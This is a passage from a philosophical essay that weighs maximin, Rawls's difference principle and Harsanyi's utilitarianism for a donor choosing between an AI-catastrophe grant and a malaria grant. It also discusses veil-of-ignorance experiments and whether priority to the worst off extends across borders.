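No donor with $10 million can buy that option. If each $10 million grant removed the same slice of the stipulated 10 percent risk, removing all of it would take 100,000 grants, or $1 trillion. If a group of donors paid for 99,999 of them, the risk would fall to one in a million, which most people would call a triumph. But extinction would still be possible, so by maximin's standard they should have spent the $999.99 billion on saving about 200 million people from malaria, assuming that so many needed saving and the price stayed at $5,000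 each. One more grant would eliminate the risk and reverse that judgement on the whole trillion. It's hard to believe that all the value lies in the last grant.

Even the full trillion would remove only the risk from AI. An asteroid or the vacuum collapse Bostrom discusses could still kill everyone, so the worst possible outcome would still be extinction. A defender of maximin could exclude these dangers as unrealistic, as Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle allows, but the same test might exclude a one-in-a-million risk from AI.

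The other repair is to replace the rule, so that the donor makes the worst result as unlikely as possible rather than as good as possible. The donor then chooses the AI grant, since only that grant lowers the chance of extinction. Many people probably mean this when they say that we should "focus on the worst case".

But this rule isn't maximin, since it compares only probabilities, which maximin ignores. It needs less information than expected utility, since a donor has to know only that the AI grant lowers the risk, not by how much. A donor may not know even that, because some safety research might also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. If the donor isn't sure whether a grant raises or lowers the risk, they can't apply the rule.

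A serious drawback of the rule is that any cut in the probability of extinction, however small, outweighs every other good. At a stipulated risk of 1 percent, the poverty grant averts more deaths in expectation, but someone following the rule still makes the AI grant. They would do so even if it removed only one part in a trillion of the risk, or if the poverty grant saved 2 million people. If they followed the rule consistently, they would move every dollar from hospitals and schools to safety as long as each dollar reduced the risk at all, except where the hospitals and schools themselves made extinction less likely.

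A more careful version comes from the debate about nuclear weapons. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) set out an argument that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons, even though this might make a less terrible outcome more likely. One premise is that a policy is superior if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. This premise applies only if the increase in the chance of the lesser evil isn't significantly greater than the decrease in the chance of the greater one, and the policy's other bad effects aren't enough to change which policy is better.

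These provisos stop the rule from overriding every other consideration, but they also stop it from supporting the AI grant. Choosing that grant over the poverty grant cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million, at the middle stipulated risk. It also raises the probability of the 2,000 deaths from zero to one, a change a million times as large. McMahan's premise therefore doesn't favour the AI grant. A donor who still wants to make it has to argue that 8 billion deaths are bad enough, compared with 2,000, to outweigh the difference in probability. On the stipulated figures they are, by four to one in expected deaths, but this argument relies on expected utility.

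### What the difference principle requires

The difference principle compares economic systems by how well the worst-off people do under them, rather than comparing possible futures. Suppose a country is choosing between two systems. In the first, unskilled workers can expect $20,000 a year and surgeons $60,000. In the second, unskilled workers can expect $24,000 and surgeons $200,000. If everything else is the same, the difference principle requires the second system, although it is much less equal, because the people at the bottom do better under it.

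The example involves whole economic systems because Rawls applied the principle to the "basic structure" of society, which is how its major institutions distribute rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists the main parts as the constitution and the courts, the rules of property and contract, and the family. Religions influence people just as deeply, but they aren't part of the basic structure because many societies manage without the support of religious institutions. Rawls began with the basic structure because it affects people's prospects profoundly and from birth.

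Rawls measured those prospects in primary goods, which are things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. The social primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the sense of one's own worth. He left out happiness because he thought that citizens could agree on who has more income or authority, but not on whose life is going better. He also measured what someone in a given position can expect to have, so probabilities matter here in a way that they don't under maximin.

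Rawls's "least advantaged" are a group, and a representative member stands for all of them. He described them as people who have had the worst luck in family background, natural talents and the course of their lives. For practical purposes, he suggested counting either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median. He admitted that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

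Rawls also ranks the difference principle third, after equal basic liberties and then fair equality of opportunity, and it applies only when a society has met those first two demands. Under this ranking, a government may not restrict free speech to raise the incomes of the poor. The ranking matters for AI because one kind of existential catastrophe is a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. A Rawlsian would object to the loss of liberty before considering the effect on incomes.

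Within its own place, though, the difference principle lets any gain to the worst off, however small, outweigh any loss to people above them, provided that the loss doesn't push those people below the worst off. Arrow thought this hard to accept. He imagined medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. The principle would seem to demand them. Rawls answered that such cases don't arise in practice because the fortunes of rich and poor are closely linked, so gains for the rich tend to help the poor too. Arrow replied that a government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor, for example by cutting both top tax rates and welfare payments. And if everyone's fortunes did rise together, the difference principle would recommend the same policies as utilitarianism.

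Arrow's reply to the general claim is good. His medical example is weaker, because Rawls deliberately avoided questions of health care by assuming that everyone's physical needs fall within a normal range. Arrow's example therefore doesn't apply, but the same assumption makes the principle harder for donors to use, since the usual benchmark for poverty relief is health care. The principle applies easily to a cash transfer. Applying it to a malaria net requires extending it to count staying alive among the goods that people need whatever else they want. That extension seems reasonable, but Rawls didn't make it in his account of the principle.

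Rawls also judged some public policies by a different standard, which he called the principle of the common interest. It ranks institutions by how well they secure the conditions that all citizens need to pursue their aims, and it applies to matters where everyone has a similar interest, such as public safety and defence in a just war. It seems to cover a government's work to prevent an AI catastrophe. To the objection that the rich gain more from safety because they have more to lose, Rawls replied that we can ignore this if the inequalities are just, but few people who worry about global poverty think today's inequalities are just.

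### Can the principle guide a donor?

Rawls would probably have said that the difference principle doesn't apply to a donor's choice. He held that his principles can't tell us, in the abstract, how to divide a given stock of goods among particular people whose needs we know. He called this allocative justice, and it concerns recipients who didn't produce the goods and aren't cooperating with one another. In such cases, he wrote, it is natural to share according to need, "or even to maximize the net balance of satisfaction". A donor with $10 million and a choice of strangers to help seems to be in this position. Someone who follows Rawls closely may therefore end up nearer to expected utility than to the difference principle.

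Arrow also read Rawls as offering principles for choosing institutions rather than for separate decisions about who gets what. He added that the principles describe an ideally just society and don't by themselves show which of two unjust societies is better. But Rawls thought the principles' order of priority could suggest which injustices to tackle first, though he expected it to fail in extreme cases.

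In Rawls's theory, individuals have natural duties. They must help others who are in need or danger if they can do so without excessive risk or loss. They must also support just institutions and help create them where none exist yet, if the burden isn't too great. Rawls thought people owe these duties to everyone, including those outside their own society. A child with malaria is in danger, and 8 billion people threatened by AI are too, on the stipulated figures. The duty to help covers both and doesn't give priority to the poorest.

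The duty to create just institutions might be a reason to prioritize global poverty. According to *Effective Altruism Global Justice and Individual Obligations* (2016), if national borders have no fundamental moral importance, then a theory that includes the difference principle will imply that severe poverty is unjust. If so, a donor has a reason to help change the institutions that keep people poor. But this is a reason to fund legal or economic reform, which is not among the grants in the worked case.

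G. A. Cohen disagreed with Rawls. As *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009) explains, he argued that principles of distributive justice should also govern the choices that the law leaves open to people. For example, a surgeon might be able to live well on $100,000 a year but refuse to work as hard for less than $200,000. Rawls's principle can allow the higher salary, because the poorest patients are better off with a hard-working surgeon. Cohen pointed out that the salary is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it. A surgeon who sincerely believed that inequalities must benefit the worst off would do the same work for less.

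Cohen also attacked Rawls's reason for applying his principles only to institutions, which is that institutions deeply shape people's lives. Cohen argued that customs no law enforces do this too, such as parents expecting their daughters to do the housework. If Rawls includes these customs in the basic structure, his principles must also apply to the personal choices that make them up. If he includes only what the law enforces, he can no longer justify that limit by how deeply institutions shape people's lives.

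Rawlsians reply that justice demands different things of institutions and individuals. *Why the Basic Structure?* describes a view on which people meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of the basic structure and doing what is necessary to sustain it, without having to benefit the worst off as much as possible. Rawls thought it a mistake to demand that every transaction be just in isolation, because nobody can keep track of how millions of separate decisions change people's relative positions. Institutions can correct the overall result through taxes and transfers, which leaves people free to get on with their own lives. In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, Scheffler (2006) defends this restriction to institutions and denies that it leads to meagre redistribution or licenses unrestrained selfishness.

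This is a good reply for the surgeon, who has a life to lead and can't calculate how each pay demand affects the poor, but it is less persuasive for the donor. Someone who has already set aside $10 million for other people loses no freedom by asking who needs it most, and charity evaluators do much of the tracking that Rawls thought impossible. There is also no world government collecting taxes to correct the result. This shows that a donor could follow the difference principle, but not that they must. Rawls's argument from the original position was about institutions, so a donor who borrows the principle needs some other reason for putting the worst off first.

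### Where the two readings agree and where they part

Suppose the donor has such a reason, treats survival as a primary good and ignores national borders for now. The AI grant also helps the poor, who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. The donor therefore has to ask which grant prevents more deaths among the least advantaged, which depends on how many people are in that group.

The next table shows the expected deaths averted within the group under the stipulated figures. It assumes that all 2,000 people the poverty grant saves belong to the group and uses the World Bank's 2024 count of 824 million people in extreme poverty.

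| Group that counts | AI grant, 1% risk | AI grant, 10% risk | AI grant, 20% risk | Poverty grant | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty (824 million) | 82 | 824 | 1,648 | 2,000 | 24% |
| Poorest half of humanity (4 billion) | 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 800 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% |

If the least advantaged are the extremely poor, the poverty grant does more for them across the whole stipulated range of risk, but if they are the poorest half of humanity, the AI grant does more once the risk passes 5 percent. The result also depends on who receives the help. If only half of the 2,000 live in extreme poverty, the break-even risk for the extremely poor falls from 24 to 12 percent.

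With the narrow group, the difference principle and outcome maximin both favour the poverty grant, but for unrelated reasons. The difference principle favours it because it helps poor people, and outcome maximin because it does some good even if everyone dies later. If the poverty grant were replaced with a $10 million music festival for wealthy people, outcome maximin would still rank the festival above the AI grant, because the guests would enjoy it even if everyone died later. The difference principle would instead favour the AI grant, which at least gives the poor a slightly better chance of survival.

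The readings can also disagree in cases without a festival. At a risk of 10 percent, if a donor counts the poorest half of humanity as least advantaged, the difference principle favours the AI grant and outcome maximin favours the poverty grant. With $1 trillion to spend at the stipulated prices, these recommendations could be reversed. Removing the whole risk of an AI catastrophe would make the worst outcome far better, so outcome maximin would favour it, provided that AI were the only threat. But at a 10 percent risk, this would avert only about 82 million expected deaths among the extremely poor, compared with 200 million if the money went to the poverty programme.

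## Deciding what odds to assume behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls defended the difference principle by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. Harsanyi had published the same idea in 1953, a few years before Rawls first used it, and it led him to a form of utilitarianism. They disagreed about what chance someone behind the veil should assign to being rich, poor, sick or well. Harsanyi thought the person should assume an equal chance of being anyone, while Rawls thought the person should reason without probabilities.

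### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a rich capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make them a minor official at best. That is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, the capitalist would have to choose between the systems without knowing their own place in either. The argument then goes as follows:

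1. An observer compares two societies, each with *n* members.
2. The observer assumes a chance of 1/*n* of being each member, with that member's tastes as well as that member's circumstances.
3. The observer is rational and therefore maximizes expected utility.
4. The expected utility of joining a society is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, where *u*₁ is the utility of the first member and so on. This is the society's average utility.
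5. The observer therefore prefers the society with the higher average.

Suppose that in one society of ten people nine have a utility of 10 and one has a utility of 2, while in another all ten have 6. The averages are 9.2 and 6, so Harsanyi's observer picks the first society. The difference principle would pick the second, because its worst-off member has 6 rather than 2. (With a fixed population the highest average is also the highest total, but this stops being true when a choice affects how many people exist.)

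The argument requires the observer to compare one person's utility with another's, which Rawls doubted anyone could do reliably. Harsanyi replied that we can't avoid it. To judge whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, we have to ask how much the students like fish, not how much we do. He thought such comparisons had a clear meaning because the same psychological laws govern everyone, so I would have your preferences if I had your biology and life history. We often get the comparisons wrong, but we still make them whenever we decide which friend needs our time more.

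### The theorem of 1955

Harsanyi also proved a separate result that uses neither a veil nor equal chances. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- Society's preferences between those prospects satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

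It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. To get equal weights, we also have to assume that everyone's utility is on a common scale and that it doesn't matter morally who occupies which position.

The premise about society's preferences is open to dispute, though it looks as harmless as the others. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example in which two people need a single indivisible good and would benefit from it equally. Tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the good to one of them, but a society that maximizes expected utility has to be indifferent, since the expected total is the same either way. Anyone who rejects utilitarianism has to reject some premise of the theorem, and this is a reasonable one to reject.

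Amartya Sen raised a different objection in 1976, which John Weymark developed in 1991. They accepted Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it was about utilitarianism. Its utilities are numbers that economists construct from a person's choices between gambles, and they needn't measure how well the person's life goes. Suppose two people dislike risk, and their choices between gambles assign utilities of 0, 6 and 10 to welfare levels of 0, 36 and 100. Their total utility is 12 if both have a welfare of 36, and 10 if one has 100 and the other has 0. Adding utilities, as Harsanyi does, therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare would favor the unequal one, by 100 to 72.

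Rawls had made the related complaint that such numbers reflect morally insignificant attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi answered with the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The ticket is worth only $1 on average. He inferred from the purchase that the buyer attaches at least a thousand times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5, perhaps because they badly need a large sum. He may be right, but the buyer may just be unusually willing to take risks, and we can't tell which from the purchase alone.

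Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that philosophers call Sen and Weymark's argument the standard objection to Harsanyi and that John Broome has replied to it. A natural defence of Harsanyi is that we have no independent scale for how much better one life is than another, so how people weigh lives in gambles may be the best scale available. The objection matters a great deal for choosing a tax system but less for choosing between the two grants, because both prevent deaths, and any scale on which every life saved counts the same will rank them the same way.

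### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi's 1975 paper is mostly an attack on Rawls. He asks the reader to imagine living in New York and choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts tomorrow, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death and the worst result of choosing New York is a poor job, so maximin recommends New York, no matter how safe the flight is or how good the Chicago job is. The same reasoning would rule out crossing a street or getting married.

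An expected utility calculation depends on the odds. If death has a utility of 0, the New York job 99 and the Chicago job 100, flying to Chicago is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below 1 percent.

Harsanyi then argued against the difference principle with a case in which a doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would gain a few months. The difference principle favors treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarianism and, in Harsanyi's view, common sense favor treating the patient who would recover.

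Rawls thought that putting the worst off first followed from Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi found this forced, because using people as a means is using their bodies or abilities for someone else's purposes, and a patient who doesn't get a scarce drug hasn't been used in that way. And if passing over the worse-off patient's small need did count as using that patient, passing over the other patient's much greater need would surely be worse. This seems right, and a donor who makes the AI grant likewise fails to help 2,000 people but doesn't use them.

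Harsanyi admitted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but claimed that it does so only where maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice or nearly the same one. Whenever the two differ widely, he claimed, maximin looks unreasonable. Keeping an untested AI model away from nuclear weapons, which passed the earlier check for maximin, fits his claim. Staying disconnected gives up so little that it also maximizes expected utility at almost any probability of misfire.

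A defender of maximin could reply that expected utility can't guide a choice when nobody has any probabilities. Harsanyi denied that this ever happens. Suppose someone can have, for free, either a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins or one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If they choose the first, they treat the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, whether or not they think in those terms. Similarly, he argued, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst result were almost certain. As with Sunstein's dogs, a choice can fit a probability that the chooser doesn't hold. But Harsanyi is right that people who refuse to estimate the odds still have to face the results of their choice.

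### Rawls's replies

Rawls agreed that equal probabilities would be reasonable if people in the original position used probabilities at all, but he thought they had no basis for using any. His veil hides more than Harsanyi's, so the people behind it don't know how rich their society is or how many people hold each position in it. They are also choosing for their whole lives and for their descendants, and Rawls thought such a serious choice needed a better basis than not knowing which outcome is more likely.

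Harsanyi's best answer is that equal odds can express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight at the outset, so they needn't be a guess about the actual odds. This meets the objection about evidence, but it makes equal weight an assumption of the argument, and someone who gives priority to the worst off will reject that assumption.

Rawls also required the parties to agree only to principles that they could keep, whatever their place turned out to be. Under average utility, the people at the bottom might have to accept less for their whole lives so that people who already had more could gain. Rawls doubted that anyone could honestly promise in advance to accept this. Harsanyi thought the objection applied more strongly to Rawls's own principle. If the original position had really taken place, anyone except the worst off could complain that an ancestor had voted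 to give the worst off too much, for example by denying the descendant a lifesaving drug. Harsanyi's reply is convincing when a life is at stake but less convincing about income, since people can accept losing a luxury more easily than losing a necessity.

Another reply was that a guaranteed minimum matters more than gains above it. Rawls's principles guarantee everyone basic liberties and a tolerable standard of living, whereas maximizing average utility guarantees neither and might permit serfdom if the masters gained enough. This reply depends on Rawls's conditions for using maximin, which the two grants don't meet.

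In 1974 Rawls replied to Harsanyi's examples that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", which applied to the design of institutions and not to a doctor with two patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a health service also has to decide whether to spend its money on the patients who would benefit most or on the sickest, and that its decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people morality would change, if it changed with scale. Rawls is easier to defend if "macro" refers to institutions rather than to numbers, because people can plan their lives around stable rules but not around a single decision. But a health service is an institution, so Harsanyi's example still needs an answer.

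### The two comparisons in the Restatement

Rawls reorganized the argument in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), where he compared his principles with two kinds of utilitarianism separately.

The first is average utility with no restrictions. Here Rawls still relies on the danger of an intolerable result that his principles rule out but average utility allows, such as losing freedom of religion because a majority would be happier without it.

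The second is a mixed view that keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees everyone a social minimum, and then maximizes average utility instead of following the difference principle. Nobody can end up enslaved or destitute under this view, so maximin reasoning gives little reason to reject it. Rawls relies instead on reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more should do so on terms that also benefit those who gain less. He thought the balance of reasons favored the difference principle, but admitted that this case was much less decisive than his case against unrestricted average utility.

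This concession matters because the mixed view is closer to what most modern utilitarians would support in practice. Rawls's strongest argument is for basic liberties and a decent minimum. It gives much less support to the claim that any gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to people above them.

Daskal thinks the dispute depends on an axiom of expected utility called continuity. In Harsanyi's example, continuity means that some chance of a crash is small enough to make the Chicago job worth the flight. A Rawlsian could deny that this holds for every loss and say that no gain in income is worth even the tiniest risk of slavery. Daskal considers this the most natural reply to Harsanyi, but argues that it can't defend the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's case for the basic liberties. The difference principle requires a society to keep raising the lowest income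 however high that income already is. The reply would justify this only if, at every level of income, including very comfortable ones, there were some loss that no gain could outweigh.

### The two grants behind the veil

In the worked case, the poverty grant saves 2,000 of the 8 billion people alive. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being any of the 8 billion, has a 1 in 4 million chance of being saved by it. At the middle stipulated risk of 10 percent, the AI grant has a 1 in 1 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Preventing it would save everyone, so the observer has a 1 in 1 million chance of being saved by the AI grant and therefore chooses it.

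Someone who rejects continuity and refuses to trade any risk of death for any other good chooses the same way. Both grants reduce the risk of death, and at 10 percent the AI grant reduces it four times as much as the other does.

However, Harsanyi's observer cares about utility, not just survival. A small child who dies of malaria loses more years of life than the average person would in a catastrophe. If the child lost twice as many, the break-even risk would rise from 2.5 to 5 percent, still below the middle estimate.

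A Rawlsian party would ask which position is worst and what each grant can do for the people in it. The worst position is probably that of a child in a very poor family who dies before growing up. The party doesn't discount this position because few people occupy it. If the worst position includes everyone in extreme poverty, and all 2,000 people whom the poverty grant saves belong to that group, the stipulated figures give these chances of being saved:

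| | Poverty grant | AI grant, 1% risk | AI grant, 10% risk | AI grant, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone alive (8 billion) | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Someone in extreme poverty (824 million) | 1 in 412,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The AI grant gives everyone the same chance of being helped. The poverty grant concentrates its help on about a tenth of humanity, so it gives a person in extreme poverty almost ten times the chance it gives a person picked at random from the whole world. A party who considers only the extremely poor therefore chooses the poverty grant throughout the stipulated range of risk.

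As before, widening the group strengthens the case for the AI grant. If the group is as narrow as possible, containing only the children who will die of malaria unless the malaria grant saves them, the AI grant helps nobody in it, whatever the estimate of AI risk. Harsanyi's observer doesn't face this problem because everyone counts from the start.

The mixed view from the Restatement gives a less definite answer. If a decent minimum includes surviving childhood malaria, some people already fall below it, which is a reason to make the poverty grant before maximizing any average. But a minimum that protects people from malaria should presumably also protect them from being killed by a machine. Both grants then help to secure the minimum, and the donor must again compare 1 in 4 million with 1 in 1 million.

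### How much of the disagreement about causes this explains

If the worst off are the extremely poor, choosing Rawls over Harsanyi raises the break-even risk from 2.5 percent to 24 percent. Between 2.5 and 20 percent, which is most of the stipulated range, a follower of Harsanyi would make the AI grant and a Rawlsian who takes this view of the worst off would make the poverty grant. But an error by the same factor in the AI grant's stipulated effect would shift the break-even risk just as much, and such an error is quite possible.

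People who argue about AI and poverty rarely disagree in this way. Greaves and MacAskill give every life the same weight, and their critic Thorstad also accepts expected value. They could all accept Harsanyi's observer and still disagree about where the money should go.

The veil of ignorance doesn't help settle disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe, because it hides only who someone is. The 1 in 8 billion chance of being a particular person follows from a count of the population, but the 10 percent risk of catastrophe is an assumption, and people don't learn anything about AI by not knowing who they are. Rawls's objection to made-up odds may therefore be more persuasive against estimates of this risk than against Harsanyi's equal chances of being anyone.

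The dispute also helps explain why some donors feel that the arithmetic misses something. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two models represent different moral ideals, so neither side has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model represents impartiality between separate people, each of whom can ask for a justification, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view, from which one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Moehler thinks neither model wins, because we have to justify the ideal before we can choose the decision rule that represents it.

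Suppose the donor had to explain the AI grant to the mother of a child who died of malaria. The donor could truthfully say that the grant gave everyone, including her, an extra 1 in 1 million chance of surviving. She could answer that her child lost a whole life so that everyone else could get a benefit too small to notice. For someone who thinks justice means justifying a choice to each person separately, her complaint is stronger than anyone else's. On Harsanyi's view, 8 billion tiny benefits add up to 8,000 lives, and the parents of those 8,000 would have complaints just as strong.

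Moehler seems right that the veil can't settle this, since each version of it builds in the ideal it is meant to support. But Harsanyi's 1955 theorem doesn't use a veil, so anyone who rejects utilitarianism still faces pressure to say which of its premises is false.

### What people choose in experiments

Starting in the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested Rawls's prediction by asking groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The students knew that the experimenters would then assign them income classes at random and pay them accordingly. They could choose to maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, or maximize the average subject to either a guaranteed floor or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Nearly four in five groups chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed floor, and almost none chose to maximize the lowest income.

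This is close to the mixed view that Rawls found hardest to argue against, and it counts against the idea that ordinary people behind a veil would choose the difference principle. It doesn't refute that idea, because the unluckiest students only went home with less money, while Rawls was thinking of people who might lose their freedom or spend their lives in poverty.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked about particular moral dilemmas, including one close to a donor's choice. As Suttie (2019) describes it in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, American participants could give $200 to a charity in India, where it would cure two people of blindness, or to one in the United States, where it would cure one. The researchers picked one participant at random and donated the $200 as that person had chosen. Before deciding,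 half of the participants imagined being one of the people affected, with a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020). This half was more likely than the other to choose the Indian charity.

The exercise involves arithmetic and imagination as well as impartiality, so any of these could have caused the effect. In another of the 2019 studies, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having an equal chance of being each person, and so a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The control group did a similar exercise with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. When both groups then judged the original dilemma, the people who had imagined equal chances were more willing to let the car sacrifice its passenger. This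 is good evidence that impartiality causes much of the effect.

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and either would live to 80 if treated. Participants who first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient were more willing to give the ventilator to the younger one. The effect was largest among older participants, who otherwise tended to oppose that choice. It appeared in both studies, which had 414 and 1,276 participants. These studies extend the 2019 finding to a new dilemma, but they aren't an independent check of the charity result because all three researchers from 2019 were on the 2021 team.

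We can't use any of these dilemmas to determine whether Harsanyi or Rawls was right, because both views recommend the same choice. Curing two blind people is better than curing one on either view, especially if the two are also poorer. The 25-year-old who dies has had a much shorter life than the 65-year-old, so giving priority to the worst off also favors the younger patient. The researchers also gave participants equal odds, while Rawls's parties have none.

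Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a case where the two views do conflict. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the worst-off members of a group or increase the group's total. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, reports that those who chose without knowing their own position tended to favor helping the worst-off. The researchers then gave some participants a new position in which their chosen principle no longer helped them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* found that people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice. Their odds of doing so were 8.6 times the control group's in the first study, though that estimate was very imprecise, and 3.8 and 3.3 times in the next two. A fourth study found no difference. Rawls wanted principles that people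 could keep after learning their place in society, so these results are somewhat encouraging for his view.

People don't always agree more behind a veil, however. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes an experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil before choosing how to divide money. They then behaved less selfishly but disagreed more, because those who valued equality and those who valued efficiency each moved further toward the value they held.

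Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but the evidence for that is weak. When people are asked what they would want for themselves, most will naturally choose a policy that gives them a five in six chance of surviving over one that gives them a one in six chance. The more interesting finding is that many of them then change their minds about what is right. This shows that their earlier judgement depended partly on whose side they were on, and that they regard this as a reason to revise it. It doesn't show that the new judgement is correct, just as the vote for a guaranteed floor doesn't show that Rawls was wrong.

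A donor can still use the exercise to check for favoritism toward people who live nearby or seem familiar, but it is less useful for choosing between the two grants. Both treatments in the charity study were certain to work, whereas the AI grant will almost certainly save nobody. A closer test would have participants choose between a 1 in 4 million chance of being among 2,000 people who are sure to be rescued and a 1 in 1 million chance that everyone is rescued, and measure how many still chose the better odds.

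## Deciding whether priority to the worst off crosses borders

Anyone who gives priority to the worst off has to say which population they mean. Rawls designed the difference principle for a single society, and a malaria grant rarely reaches the least advantaged people in a rich society. A cleaner in Ohio may be among the poorest Americans and still live on far more than $3 a day, with almost no risk of malaria.

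Suppose the donor in the worked case is American and counts only the poorest tenth of Americans, about 34 million people. The poverty grant saves none of them. On the stipulated figures, the AI grant averts 3.4 expected deaths among them at a risk of 1 percent, 34 at 10 percent and 68 at 20 percent, so it does better at every level of risk. When the group was everyone in extreme poverty, the poverty grant did better at every level. (At 10 percent, the AI grant costs about $294,000 per death averted among the poorest Americans, so a donor who cared only about them would also want to look at clinics near their homes.)

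### Rawls's contract between peoples

Rawls gave his own answer in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He kept the original position for a single society and added a second one, in which the parties represent whole peoples. They don't know the size of their people's territory or population, or its strength, natural resources or level of economic development. Rawls also wanted the agreement to suit what he called decent peoples, which aren't liberal but are peaceful, respect human rights and consult their members.

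Rawls thought the parties would adopt eight principles, most of them familiar from international law, and that a global difference principle would not be among them. Under the first seven, peoples are independent and equal, and they must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and with restraint, and honour human rights. The eighth is a duty to assist what Rawls called burdened societies, whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent political system.

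The duty of assistance aims to make a burdened society able to manage its own affairs reasonably, and it ends once the society can do so, even if the society is still fairly poor. Rawls thought a people's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and institutions, and he contrasted Japan, which has few resources and did well, with Argentina, which has many and struggled. He also cited the economist Amartya Sen, whose study of four famines found that the fall in food production need not have caused a famine under a decent government. Rawls therefore expected advice and insistence on human rights, especially women's rights, to achieve more than handing out funds, though he accepted that money is often essential.

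Rawls defended the cut-off with two examples. In one, two liberal or decent countries start with the same wealth and population. One decides to save more and industrialize, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. A global difference principle with no cut-off would keep taxing it for the other's benefit, which he found unacceptable because both peoples had chosen freely.

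The other example concerns population policy. Both countries start with fast-growing populations, and both give women the basic elements of equal justice. The first emphasizes these elements more, women flourish in its politics and economy, and its population stops growing. In the second, women freely hold religious and social values that keep the birth rate high. The first country ends up twice as rich as the second, and Rawls again saw no reason to tax it.

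These examples are much less persuasive when applied to a child born in the poorer country forty years later, who chose neither its savings rate nor the size of its families, than when applied to the people who made those choices. Both examples are also set in a world where every people already has decent institutions. Rawls conceded that a global principle is understandably appealing in the actual world, with its crippling poverty. He objected to a principle that would apply forever, and thought that one with a suitable cut-off might differ from his own duty of assistance mainly in taxation and administration.

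### The case for a global principle

Rawls's critics mostly argue from his own premises. He held that people don't deserve the social class they are born into, so institutions shouldn't let it settle their prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) reports that many commentators found it inconsistent to apply this reasoning only within a country, because nobody deserves their citizenship either. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), the philosopher Thomas Pogge made this argument against an earlier lecture version of Rawls's book. He observed that it hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but it matters a great deal whether they are born Mexican or American, so Americans need to justify to a Mexican why Americans should have so much better prospects.

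Charles Beitz had already offered two arguments for extending Rawls's theory across borders, one of which would hold even if countries never traded. Rawls thought nobody deserves their natural talents. People often reply that talents are part of who we are, but they can't say the same of natural resources. Beitz (1979) wrote in *Political Theory and International Relations* that nobody can take the sort of pride in the diamonds under their back yard that they take in playing the piano well. Parties who didn't know what lay under their own country would therefore agree to share resources, or the income from them, so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

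Beitz's other argument starts from economic ties between countries. Rawls applied principles of justice to society as a system of cooperation that produces benefits and burdens, and he assumed for simplicity that each society was self-contained. Since trade, investment and international finance also produce benefits and burdens, Beitz concluded that the veil should hide people's nationality too. In this global original position the parties represent individuals, and if Rawls's arguments for the difference principle hold within a single society, they would choose it for the world.

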